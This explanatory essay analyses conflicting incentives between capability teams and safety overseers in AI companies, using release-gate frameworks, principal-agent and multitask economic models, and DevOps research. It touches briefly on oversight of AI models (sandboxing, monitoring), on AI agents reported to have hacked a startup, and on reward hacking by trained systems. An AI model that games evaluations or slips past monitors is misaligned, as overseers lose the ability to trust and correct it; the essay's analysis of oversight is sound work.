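# Misaligned incentives between capability development and oversight in AI companies

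## What do capability development and oversight mean in an AI company?

A company that builds advanced AI systems does both capability development and oversight. Capability development means making a system able to do more and turning it into a product. Oversight means testing, monitoring and securing the system and, where needed, holding it back. The company needs both, but it usually rewards them differently. Developers, who do capability development, gain when a better system arrives sooner. Overseers, who do oversight, have the job of finding problems, which delay systems. When rewards give the two groups conflicting goals like this, their incentives are misaligned.

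This can happen without anybody lying, cutting corners or being bad at their job. Two honest people with different rewards will often read the same ambiguous test result differently, and neither has to be unreasonable. (AI researchers also call a model "misaligned" when it pursues something other than what its makers intended. Overseers spend much of their time looking for misalignment in that second sense.)

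### From training to release

A frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any that exists at the time, passes several release gates before it reaches the public. At each gate, someone must approve the model before the company trains it further, uses it internally or sells it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a good deal about its gates and is the main example here. Other companies' policies have a similar outline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists tests during training, before deployment and after it, along with conditions for halting development.

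In training, the first stage, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a numerical score for each attempt and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Research teams work to make the model more capable at this stage, choosing the tasks and aiming for higher scores. Security staff confine the model to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts first among its safeguards for the research stage. Other overseers look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking these signs from one training step to the next and using the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

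The question of who must approve the next stretch of training is less settled. In 2025, OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at its highest danger level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Without such a requirement, a run continues until someone objects. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI called that an aspiration.

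Next, the company's own staff begin using the model to write code and run experiments, and it may help build its successor. Developers have a reason to want this early because it speeds up their own work. Oversight gets harder because the model now has access to tools and internal infrastructure that it lacked in the sandbox. Overseers test whether the model behaves as intended and monitor what it does on real tasks. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, a model may be approved for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company records its reasons.

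*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know much less about how companies decide to deploy a system internally than about how they decide to release one to the public. It cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal governance for such decisions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives a structural reason to worry. Customers need a product to stay compatible with their own software, so companies release it in stable versions, and each new version is an occasion to check it. But staff adjust an internal system continuously, with no natural point at which to stop and check it, and the public cannot see when something goes wrong.

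Testing before release is the most formal step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), overseers run automated tests for two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI then requires safeguards against malicious users before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

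The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend release, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group also commits to making its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, so it gives some weight to avoiding delay before leadership sees its recommendation.

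OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so details may have changed. Anthropic has likewise left the final decision to executives. Earlier versions of its policy assigned that decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

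Product and sales teams push hardest at the release stage, because they have customers waiting and a launch date to keep. Oversight continues after the launch. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described teams that write the rules for using its models, watch for violations, act against violators and share what they learn with the safety teams that work earlier in the process.

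The conflict between capability development and oversight can arise well before the final meeting about a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, determine much of what executives can know when they consider a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, which they find are held by different parties across the industry. A similar division exists inside a single company, where developers build, overseers check, and executives who answer for both revenue and safety have the authority to stop a release.

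### Who does the oversight

Five jobs make up most of oversight. Evaluation staff design and run the tests. Alignment researchers try to make the model less likely to take harmful or unauthorised actions. Monitoring staff detect and respond to worrying behaviour, and security staff limit what the model can reach or affect. (OpenAI distinguished alignment, monitoring and security in roughly this way in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.) Security staff also protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Release reviewers, such as the Safety Advisory Group, weigh the evidence from everyone else and make a recommendation.

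Many people do both oversight and capability development, from OpenAI's "vice president of research and safety", quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, to staff well below that rank. A researcher who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully has probably made it both safer and easier to sell. A test of hacking skill measures both danger, which matters to overseers, and progress, which matters to developers. Outside checkers can end up in a similar position. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to give four independent organisations access to its internal systems, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training for debugging as well as for alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. "Developer" and "overseer" are therefore names for roles, and one person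 can hold both in the same week and have to divide their time between them.

### Incentives, principals and agents

An incentive is anything that makes one course of action better than another for the person choosing. The obvious incentive is money, which includes salary, bonuses and equity, a share in the ownership of the company that gains value when investors expect the company to grow. People in AI companies also work for promotion, headcount (permission to hire) and credit, such as a name on a launch announcement, and they try to avoid blame. They also need computing power, which is scarce, because a research team cannot run its experiments without it. Oversight draws on the same supply, since a processor being used to monitor one model is not available to train the next. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

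A company can give its staff an incentive to move fast without designing a bonus scheme to reward speed. If it celebrates launches and promotes the people behind them, staff will conclude that working on launches helps their careers.

Economists analyse such situations with principal-agent theory, which Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes as the study of the opportunities, costs and tradeoffs of delegating economic activity. He names a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling as its classic paper. A principal is a party who wants work done, such as a car owner who takes a car with noisy brakes to a garage. An agent is the party who does the work and may want something else, such as the mechanic, who earns more from fitting new brakes than from a small adjustment. The owner cannot easily tell which of the two the car needed. If she could, the mechanic's different interest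 would matter much less. (An "AI agent", a program that plans and acts with little supervision, takes its name from a different use of the word, although Kolt argues that the economic theory throws light on those agents too.)

A company has layers of these relationships. Its directors are the principal of the chief executive, who is the principal of both developers and overseers. The executive who approves a release is therefore also an agent, with a career and a shareholding to consider. Each principal knows less about the model than the people one level down.

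A principal who cannot observe what they want often rewards a proxy metric instead, which is a measurable quantity used in its place. For example, a call centre wants to solve its callers' problems, but that is hard to measure, so it pays its staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. Staff can then earn more by ending calls early.

Developers and overseers both use stand-in measurements of this sort. Developers use scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), numbers of users, and revenue. Overseers use safety tests. OpenAI explains that nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, "so we rely on proxies". A stand-in does no harm by itself, and often there is nothing better. It becomes a proxy metric, with the same problem as in the call centre, once somebody's launch or promotion depends on the result.

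### Visible progress and invisible prevention

The difficulty is worse for overseers than for developers because overseers' successes are harder to see. Suppose a team raises a model's score on a programming test from 60 to 70 per cent in March. Anyone with access can rerun the test, and the company knows when the model improved and who improved it. Now suppose that in the same month an overseer finds a flaw that could have helped criminals break into hospitals' computers, and the company fixes it. If no attack has happened by June, the company has no event to credit to the overseer, and it can't tell whether the fix averted a disaster or no criminal would ever have found the flaw.

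Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that an accident costs $10 billion. The safeguard is then worth $100 million a year on average, which would justify a fairly large team. But the chance of a year without an accident is 98 per cent without the safeguard and 99 per cent with it, so one such year is almost no evidence that the safeguard works. Even ten such years in a row are weak evidence, because if the years are independent, the chance of that run is about 82 per cent without the safeguard and 90 per cent with it.

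With frontier models, the company may not even know the first of those numbers. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that some safeguards have to guard against harms that have never occurred, so there is no past accident rate to improve on. OpenAI also observes that when safeguards block a model's actions, they limit what researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without them. This removes some of the evidence that the safeguards are useful. Detecting rare failures may also require prolonged observation.

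The downsides of prevention, on the other hand, are easy to see. A delay shows up in the launch calendar, and monitoring shows up in the computing budget. Whether an overseer holds back a dangerous model or a harmless one, the only result visible at first is a late product.

This asymmetry has limits. Actual harm can be extremely visible, and fear of blame may make some overseers more cautious than the evidence warrants. Reported near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, make prevention somewhat easier to see. Overseers can also count the flaws they find, but the count is a questionable basis for rewards because it may rise when testing improves or when the models get worse. The multitask problem, a model from economics, describes how people behave when only some of their tasks can be measured and rewarded.

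The first question is why the conflict persists among honest and competent people, even when a company understands it and could change its rewards. The second is how evident the conflict is in what AI companies have done, as opposed to what their frameworks provide for. The third is what would reduce it. Companies might make overseers more independent of developers, or give the two groups a shared metric. Since AI systems now do part of the building and part of the checking, companies might also change the objectives on which they train those systems.

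## Why do teams rewarded for speed and teams rewarded for stability keep clashing?

Software companies had this conflict long before AI companies did. Their developers write new features, while a separate operations team keeps the servers running and deals with breakdowns. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the company's method of running large services, attributes the split to the different skills the two jobs need. Once separated, developers want to launch features and see people use them, while operations staff want nothing to break while they are on call. Google found that roughly 70 per cent of outages result from changes to a live system, so every launch risks creating repair work for the operations team.

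Developers can't decently say that they want to launch anything at any time, and operations staff can't decently say that they never want to change anything again, so they fight over procedure. Operations staff introduce launch reviews, which may grow to check for every problem that has ever caused an outage. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips", installing new code in an inactive state and turning it on later by changing a setting. They also divide up the product so that fewer features need a review. The company can end up with a longer review that covers fewer of its changes.

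Another chapter, Google's *Embracing Risk*, attributes the tension to performance evaluation. Google judges product developers largely on how fast they deliver and reliability engineers on how reliable the service is. Each team also knows things that the other doesn't, since developers see how much work a release takes and reliability engineers see how the service is holding up. They argue about how much to test, how often to release, and how long to try a new version on a few users before everyone gets it. Most teams settle into some informal balance, but as Google points out, one can rarely prove that the balance is a good one and doesn't simply reflect who negotiates better. (Google's own remedy is the error budget, an agreed amount of failure per period.)

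*10 deploys per day* (Allspaw and Hammond, 2009), a well-known talk about the photo-sharing site Flickr, added poor communication as a second cause. Flickr made ten full deployments (new versions of the site) on a normal day, according to the session summary reprinted by Data Center Knowledge (2009). The talk described a vicious circle at companies less happy with their arrangements. Operations staff say no all the time because the site breaks unexpectedly, the site breaks because nobody tells them anything, and nobody tells them anything because they say no all the time.

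Allspaw and Hammond argued that the job of operations staff, like that of developers, is to enable the business, which requires change, rather than to keep the site stable. They recommended small, frequent changes, shared metrics, and the same kind of feature flags that developers in more divided companies use to get around reviews. At Flickr the flags were also a safety measure, because staff could use them to turn off a troublesome feature. The talk is two people's account of a company where cooperation went well, so we can't infer from it how often their advice works elsewhere.

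### One estimate, three thresholds

Better communication might break the vicious circle, but two teams that share all their information and agree on how likely a release is to fail can still disagree about whether to go ahead. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an AI company earns $10 million from a sound release and loses $90 million from one with a serious fault. If p is the probability of a serious fault, a release earns on average 10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p million dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.10. So 0.10 is the company's release threshold, the highest probability of a serious fault at which it would approve a release.

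Developers and overseers have different stakes in a release that has probability p of being faulty. Developers gain 1 from a sound release, through credit or a bonus, and lose 1 from a faulty one. Their average gain is 1 − 2p, so they want to release whenever p is below 0.50. Overseers gain nothing from a sound release and lose 1 from a faulty one. They also lose 0.02 each time they hold a release back, because this annoys their colleagues. Approving a release loses them p on average, so they approve only when p is below 0.02.

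| | Sound release | Faulty release | Hold | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | +10 | −90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Developers | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overseers | 0 | −1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

If someone gains G from a sound release, loses L from a faulty one and loses H from a hold, their threshold is (G + H) / (G + L). The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of G, L and H, so doubling all three for the developers would leave theirs at 0.50.

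When the chance of a fault is between 0.02 and 0.50, the two teams disagree even though they share the same estimate, and each is sometimes wrong from the company's point of view. Suppose the developers get their way on ten releases that each have a 0.15 chance of a fault. On average, 8.5 are sound and the developers gain a net 7, but the company loses 50. Suppose instead that the overseers get their way on ten releases that each have a 0.05 chance of a fault. Holding all ten loses them 0.2, compared with an average of 0.5 for approving them, but the company gives up an average profit of 50. The company will therefore be too cautious if a release needs both teams' consent, and too reckless if developers can release on their own authority.

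Changing the rewards could align the two teams, but this is difficult in practice. Developers would have a threshold of 0.10 if they lost 9 from a faulty release, and overseers would have the same threshold if each hold cost them 0.10. But a company can withhold a bonus much more easily than it can make an employee pay back nine bonuses. The right threshold also changes with the stakes. If a more dangerous model could cost the company 9,990 and still earn it only 10, the company should release it only when p is below 0.001. Even the original overseers, with their threshold of 0.02, would then approve too readily. A company that sets rewards once a year can't easily adjust them to the stakes of each model.

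### Why more evidence may not end the dispute

The two teams in the example already agree about the risk, so another test may not settle their dispute. A new result will end it only if it moves their shared estimate below 0.02 or above 0.50.

Suppose both teams put the chance of a fault at 10 per cent and have a fairly good test, which catches 80 per cent of faulty models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be faulty and 900 sound. The test would pass 20 of the faulty ones and 810 of the sound ones, so a model that passes still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being faulty, which is slightly too high for the overseers. The test would fail 80 faulty models and 90 sound ones, so a model that fails has a 47 per cent chance of being faulty, which is still low enough for the developers. Neither result would change what either team wants.

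The test couldn't change either team's decision, so neither has a reason to spend a week on it. The company does have a reason, because the result could change its decision. Without the test, it breaks even on average by releasing at 0.10. If it tests every model and releases only those that pass, it earns 6.3 per model on average, before paying for the test.

A second test could settle the disagreement. Two passes would bring the estimate down to about 0.5 per cent, and two failures would raise it to 88 per cent. One pass and one failure would leave it at about 16 per cent, and the teams would disagree as much as before. These figures assume that the tests make their mistakes independently. If both miss the same kind of fault, the second pass adds little evidence.

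An executive often decides after hearing from both teams, which tempts each team to slant its evidence. Suppose the executive uses the company's threshold of 0.10. If the honest estimate is 0.15, developers would prefer to show 0.09. If it is 0.05, overseers would prefer to show 0.11. A team can slant its evidence without lying, by choosing tests that suit it, stopping after a welcome result, or blaming an unwelcome one on a mistake in the set-up. Its members may believe that they are correcting the other side's bias.

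An executive who expects both teams to slant their reports will discount them. An honest team then does worse than one that exaggerates, so it has a reason to exaggerate too. Economists call efforts to sway a decision maker "influence activities". According to earlier research summarised in *Leveraging resistance to change and the skunk works model of innovation* (Fosfuri and Rønde, 2009), these activities take resources from more productive uses, slow decisions and sometimes prevent change altogether.

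### Why a company may accept the conflict

Even a well-run company might not get rid of this conflict, although so far it looks like pure waste. *Overt Interfunctional Conflict (and its Reduction Through Business Strategy)* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1995) gives one reason. In its economic model, the production department wants long runs of the same product, and the sales department wants a broad range of products. The departments fight by presenting arguments that damage each other's position.

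*Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies*, by Rotemberg and Saloner, suggests a possible source of such preferences. It assumes that a company can reward employees for an idea only if the company adopts it. On that assumption, an engineer who has found a way to make long runs cheaper has a personal stake in long runs and will want the company to reject plans that would shorten them.

The conflict is useful to management because each department has to find facts to weaken the other's case, such as the real cost of a broader product range. In an AI company, overseers have a reason to look for model flaws that developers would rather not find, and developers have a reason to look for false alarms in the overseers' tests. If the company rewarded everyone for the same thing, it might learn less about both problems. This is one argument for having separate advocates for speed and safety, and a reason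 a company may knowingly tolerate some conflict between them.

Rotemberg and Saloner show that conflict can exceed the level that maximises profit, even after counting the value of the information. An earlier version of their work, *Overt Interfunctional Conflict*, considers two ways a company can avoid conflict. It can change how it pays people, or it can concentrate its innovative talent in one department, which may then dominate the company. An AI company could in principle reduce disputes the second way, by putting nearly all its best researchers in capability development, but this would be a poor solution because disputes would fall as a result of overseers seldom being able to make a strong case.

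Fosfuri and Rønde's own model also suggests that conflict between departments can help a company. In the model, a research department promotes a new technology, and a production department, which would bear the cost of switching, resists by improving the old one. The threat from the other makes each department work harder, and companies do better when the two are fairly evenly matched. One example is the chemical company DuPont, which in the 1950s considered replacing nylon with polyester in car tyres. The nylon engineers improved their material so much that management shelved the polyester. Fosfuri and Rønde also cite a 1986 study of 61 product introductions at a large chemical company, where products tended to succeed more often when the goals of research and production were less compatible.

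I would be careful about carrying this over to AI.

The nylon engineers' resistance left DuPont with better nylon, but an overseer's objection helps an AI company only if it is correct or leads to a repair. In these models, the value of conflict also depends on its effect on the company's profit. A faulty AI system can harm people who are neither its owners nor its customers, so the most profitable amount of conflict may leave them with too little protection.

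### Do speed and stability really trade off?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that faster releases mean more failures. The best-known evidence against this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that joined Google Cloud in 2018. DevOps is the movement to bring development and operations together. DORA surveys technology workers about how their teams deliver software and how well it goes.

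Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls in his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that the 2013 results showed several deployments a day were feasible, and that reliability seemed to require smaller, much more frequent ones. According to *DORA 2025 Faster But Are We Any Better* (2025), the early reports found that the best teams could deploy hundreds of times a day and still have lower failure rates than their peers.

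A plausible explanation is that a small change has fewer places where something can go wrong, and staff can find and undo a fault more quickly. In the example above, small changes reduce both the probability of a serious fault and the loss if one occurs. When the probability falls below 0.02, developers, overseers and the company all want to release, so they have nothing to argue about. Good engineering can therefore make the conflict rarer without changing anyone's rewards. It helps less when a company can't divide a release into small steps or take it back. For example, an AI company can't recall stolen model weights the way Flickr could switch off a bad feature.

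Software teams that used more AI seemed to be both slower and less reliable. According to *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a report by the software vendor Encore, DORA found in 2024 that each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability.

For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It measured throughput by how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. It measured instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. This time, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted for speed but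 the systems around them have not yet caught up. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised throughput improved first, since there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

The evidence from 2026 is weaker but points in a similar direction. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a later DORA report on the returns from AI, gives a modelled rise from 5 to 6 per cent in the share of changes that fail. It also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60 per cent and incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) by 242 per cent. Together, these two increases would mean that teams made about half as many pull requests as before, which is hard to reconcile with the post's report that they completed more coding tasks. The figures may come from different samples.

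Records of what teams did avoid some of the problems with surveys. CircleCI, a company that automates the building and testing of software, analysed more than 28 million automated runs, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. Average throughput rose by 59 per cent in a year, but the top 5 per cent of teams accounted for most of the gain. AI-generated code also broke more often and took longer to fix.

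These correlations cannot show what would happen if a particular team sped up. Excellent automated tests, for example, could allow a team to deploy often and rarely break anything. A team without such tests that deployed as often might well have more failures. The findings about AI have the same problem. Teams under heavy pressure to deliver may adopt AI tools sooner and also check their work less, in which case problems caused by the pressure would be attributed to the tools. Survey respondents may also misjudge their own teams' performance.

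DORA's measures also count failures without accounting for how bad they are. Google's *Embracing Risk* contrasts two faults in a contacts application. One sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Google would fix the first quickly but might shut the whole service down for the second. If each fault came from one deployment that needed immediate repair, each would add the same amount to a team's failure rate. Overseers in AI companies worry most about rare and very serious failures, and a team's failure rate could improve for years while the chance of such a failure rose.

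## What happens when progress can be measured and safety cannot?

A company can't easily pay its staff for preventing failures that it can't measure, but it can reward the work it does measure and hope that they do the rest too. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects examples of this. One insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because customers complained when the company paid too little but usually kept quiet when it paid too much. Checking a doubtful claim also took time, and the company wanted claims paid within two days.

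Kerr also lists cases where managers reward behaviour that conflicts with what they say they want. They hope for quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects", or they hope to hear bad news early but reward people who bring good news. He blames this partly on managers' liking for simple numbers and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also blames hypocrisy, since some managers may be getting exactly the behaviour they want. An AI company that rewards launches may care more about launches than it admits. Boettger and Greer (1994) defend some of these arrangements in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once.

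Kerr's cases are anecdotes. They make the pattern easy to recognise, but a company can't use them to work out how large a reward has to be before it does harm, or when a reward would do good.

### A worker with two tasks

Holmström and Milgrom built the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies that model to trained AI systems. They wanted to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test leaves out.

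The previous section's example had two teams with different rewards. Here a single worker or team divides effort between capability work and checking. The company can't observe effort directly. At best it has a measure of each task, which equals the effort plus random noise. Pay is linear, meaning a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured unit. The worker dislikes risk, so the company has to offer a higher wage if the bonus depends heavily on luck.

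Effort also has a cost to the worker, such as tiredness or lost evenings. If c is capability effort and s is checking effort, a simple version of this cost is

½(c² + s²) + g × c × s.

Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, links the tasks. When g is positive, effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, as when both draw on the same working week. Economists call such tasks substitutes. When g is negative, effort on one makes effort on the other easier, and the tasks are complements.

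Holmström and Milgrom also drop the usual assumption that people do nothing without a bonus. In their model, a worker may enjoy working up to a point. If the company can't measure checking, the worker's own motivation is the only reason to do it.

Suppose, then, that g is 0.5 and that the worker has an inner motive worth 1 per unit for each task. The company pays a bonus of b per unit of capability work and nothing for checking. The worker increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

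- for capability work, 1 + b = c + g × s
- for checking, 1 = s + g × c

Solving the two equations gives c = (1 + b − g) / (1 − g²) and s = (1 − g(1 + b)) / (1 − g²). We assume a unit of capability work is worth 1 to the company and a unit of checking is worth 3.

| Bonus | Capability effort | Checking effort | Gross value | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
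| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

A bonus of 1 triples capability effort and reduces net value to zero. The worker's total effort rises from 1.33 to 2 units, and the worker still cares about checking as much as before. A manager who saw only the capability measure would probably consider the bonus a great success.

### When does a bonus do harm?

Each extra unit of bonus adds 1 / (1 − g²) to capability effort and takes g / (1 − g²) away from checking. If a unit of capability work is worth p and a unit of checking is worth q, gross value changes by

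(p − g × q) / (1 − g²).

The bottom of this fraction is positive, so the bonus raises gross value only if p is greater than g × q. In the example, p is 1 and g × q is 1.5, so the bonus lowers it. Had checking been worth 1.5 instead of 3, g × q would have been 0.75 and gross value would have risen. (The formula applies only while the worker still does some checking. After that there is none left to lose.)

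A company therefore needs to know how much checking is worth before it can tell whether to reward capability work. This is hard to learn when successful prevention leaves so little evidence. If the company in the example wrongly thought checking was worth 1, it would compare 1 with 0.5 and introduce the bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom's formula also counts the worker's satisfaction and the cost of risk. With a perfect measure of capability work and no measure of checking, the best bonus is p − g × q. This is −0.5 in the example, which means the company would do best to charge the worker for capability work. Holmström and Milgrom point out that such a charge fails if workers can lower their measured performance without losing anything. A researcher could, for example, leave some results out of a report. The best available bonus is then zero, even though capability work is valuable and the company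 can measure it perfectly.

### Noisy measures and distorted ones

Most companies have some way to measure checking, even if it is a poor one. Holmström and Milgrom show that noise in this measure is a reason to weaken the bonus for capability work as well as the bonus for checking.

A company can get a worker to do more checking by raising the reward for checking or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. As the measure of checking gets noisier, raising the reward for checking becomes expensive, because a bonus based on that measure depends more on luck and the worker wants a higher wage to accept the risk. So the company pays a smaller bonus for checking. If it left the bonus for capability work unchanged, the worker would shift effort from checking to capability work, so the company has to reduce that bonus too.

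In this example, g is still 0.5, but a unit of either kind of work is now worth 2. The worker's aversion to risk is 1, and the company can always measure capability work perfectly. If it can also measure checking perfectly, Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of 2 for each task. If the noise in the checking measure has a variance of 1, the best bonus falls to 1 for checking and 1.5 for capability work. With a variance of 3, it is 0.5 for checking and 1.25 for capability work.

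Developers can benefit from better safety tests, because a company that measures safety checks more accurately can reward capability work more strongly without leading staff to neglect those checks.

A measure can be free of noise and still reward the wrong thing. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, finds that contracts that pay for something other than the employer's real objective generally fail to produce the best possible behaviour, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. How well such a contract works depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

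A company can count exactly how many flaws an overseer reports, but a bonus based on that count could reward less valuable work. In a week, the overseer could either find ten trivial flaws worth 1 each or search for a serious flaw worth 100, with a one-in-five chance of finding it. The search is worth 20 on average and the trivial flaws only 10, but the search would add an average of just 0.2 to the count, while the trivial flaws would add 10. Noise tends to even out over many weeks, but this distortion would be just as large after a year. A larger bonus would only make it more attractive to collect trivial flaws.

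### What if safety work helps capability work?

Someone who does both jobs might object that the tasks don't compete. An engineer with good tests finds bugs sooner, and a researcher who has just trained a model has a fair idea of where it will break. If effort on one task makes the other easier, g is negative and the conclusion reverses.

With g at −0.5 and everything else as in the first example, the worker puts 2 units into each task without a bonus. A bonus of 1 for capability work raises capability effort to 3.33 and checking effort to 2.67. Net value rises from 6 to 6.67. When g is negative, p is always greater than g × q, so the company doesn't need to know how much checking is worth. A company that wrongly assumed the tasks competed might weaken its bonuses and end up with less capability work and less checking.

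This argument is good where its premise holds, but the premise is narrower than it sounds. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, it matters whether work on one task makes the other easier for the worker. Whether each task makes the other more valuable in the finished product doesn't matter in the same way. Customers may refuse to buy a powerful model they can't trust, which would make capability and safety complements in the product. But this doesn't make checking the model's safety any easier for an employee whose bonus depends on capability alone.

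Holmström and Milgrom illustrate the point with home improvements. Homeowners hate delays, yet they seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time. In the model, the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder ignores things that are hard to measure, such as detail and courtesy. The builder can move attention freely between parts of the job, so any bonus for speed would draw all of it away from those things. The best contract is therefore a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, and Holmström and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality.

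"Checking" covers several tasks, which may have different values of g. Routine tests that catch bugs early probably help the people building a model. A month-long search for a rare and dangerous behaviour uses staff and computing power, and may bring the people who want to launch nothing but a delay. A capability bonus could therefore lead to more routine testing and fewer long searches, even as the total amount of checking went up.

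The sign of g is an empirical question, and the best direct test comes from factories. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) introduced a bonus for quantity at Chinese factories and hired inspectors to record quality without the workers' knowledge. They collected more than 2,200 data points on 126 workers. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with a flat basic wage. In the 2013 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues reported a large rise in quantity and a sharp fall in quality for this group. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, produced slightly more with no change in quality.

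One possible explanation is that the piece-rate workers had already cut quality as far as they could, like the worker in the example whose checking has reached zero. If so, a new bonus would reduce checking most among salaried staff who now do it willingly. The experiment can't establish the sign of g in AI research, where the tasks are very different and faults are much harder to inspect.

### Weaker bonuses and stricter rules

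The most direct remedy in the model is to weaken the bonus on the measurable task. Holmström and Milgrom give a reason for this beyond the numbers above. If attention moves freely between tasks and neither earns a bonus, a worker who is content to put in a certain amount of effort doesn't mind how it is divided. The employer can then ask for two days of checking a week and expect to get them. Once one task pays more, that request conflicts with the worker's interest.

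In an AI company, b includes promotion and credit as well as cash. In slides on the Nobel Prize website (2018), Bengt Holmström notes that multitasking matters whichever instrument an employer uses. Lowering b also reduces capability work. In the example, removing a bonus of 1 cuts capability effort by two-thirds, which a company racing competitors may be unwilling to accept.

Rules can replace some of the missing incentives. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict a worker's outside activities more tightly when the main job is hard to measure, and they see bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to this difficulty. A compulsory test before release works similarly, because developers can't save time by skipping it. But the rule guarantees only that the test takes place, and someone in a hurry may still do it badly. Companies can also assign capability work and safety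 checks to different people, so that a strong bonus for capability work doesn't tempt those doing the checks.

### Paying for safety when harm is rare

Inspection lets a company check safety work before anything goes wrong. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models an agent who chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. The agent receives a share of the value produced, but loses the whole share if harm occurs or an inspector finds the safety step missing. The paper is mainly concerned with technology companies and their regulators, but the reasoning also applies to a company and one of its teams.

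Without inspections, even the largest share of the rewards may not be enough to make a team take a safety step. Suppose a project is worth 100, the safety step costs the team 2, and the chance of harm without it is 1 per cent. Even if the team received the whole 100, skipping the step would save it 2 and lose it only 1 on average. Fallah and Jordan prove the general result that if harm is rare enough compared with the cost of safety, no linear payment can make the team take the safety step. This is discouraging for AI companies, because the failures that overseers worry about most are meant to be very rare.

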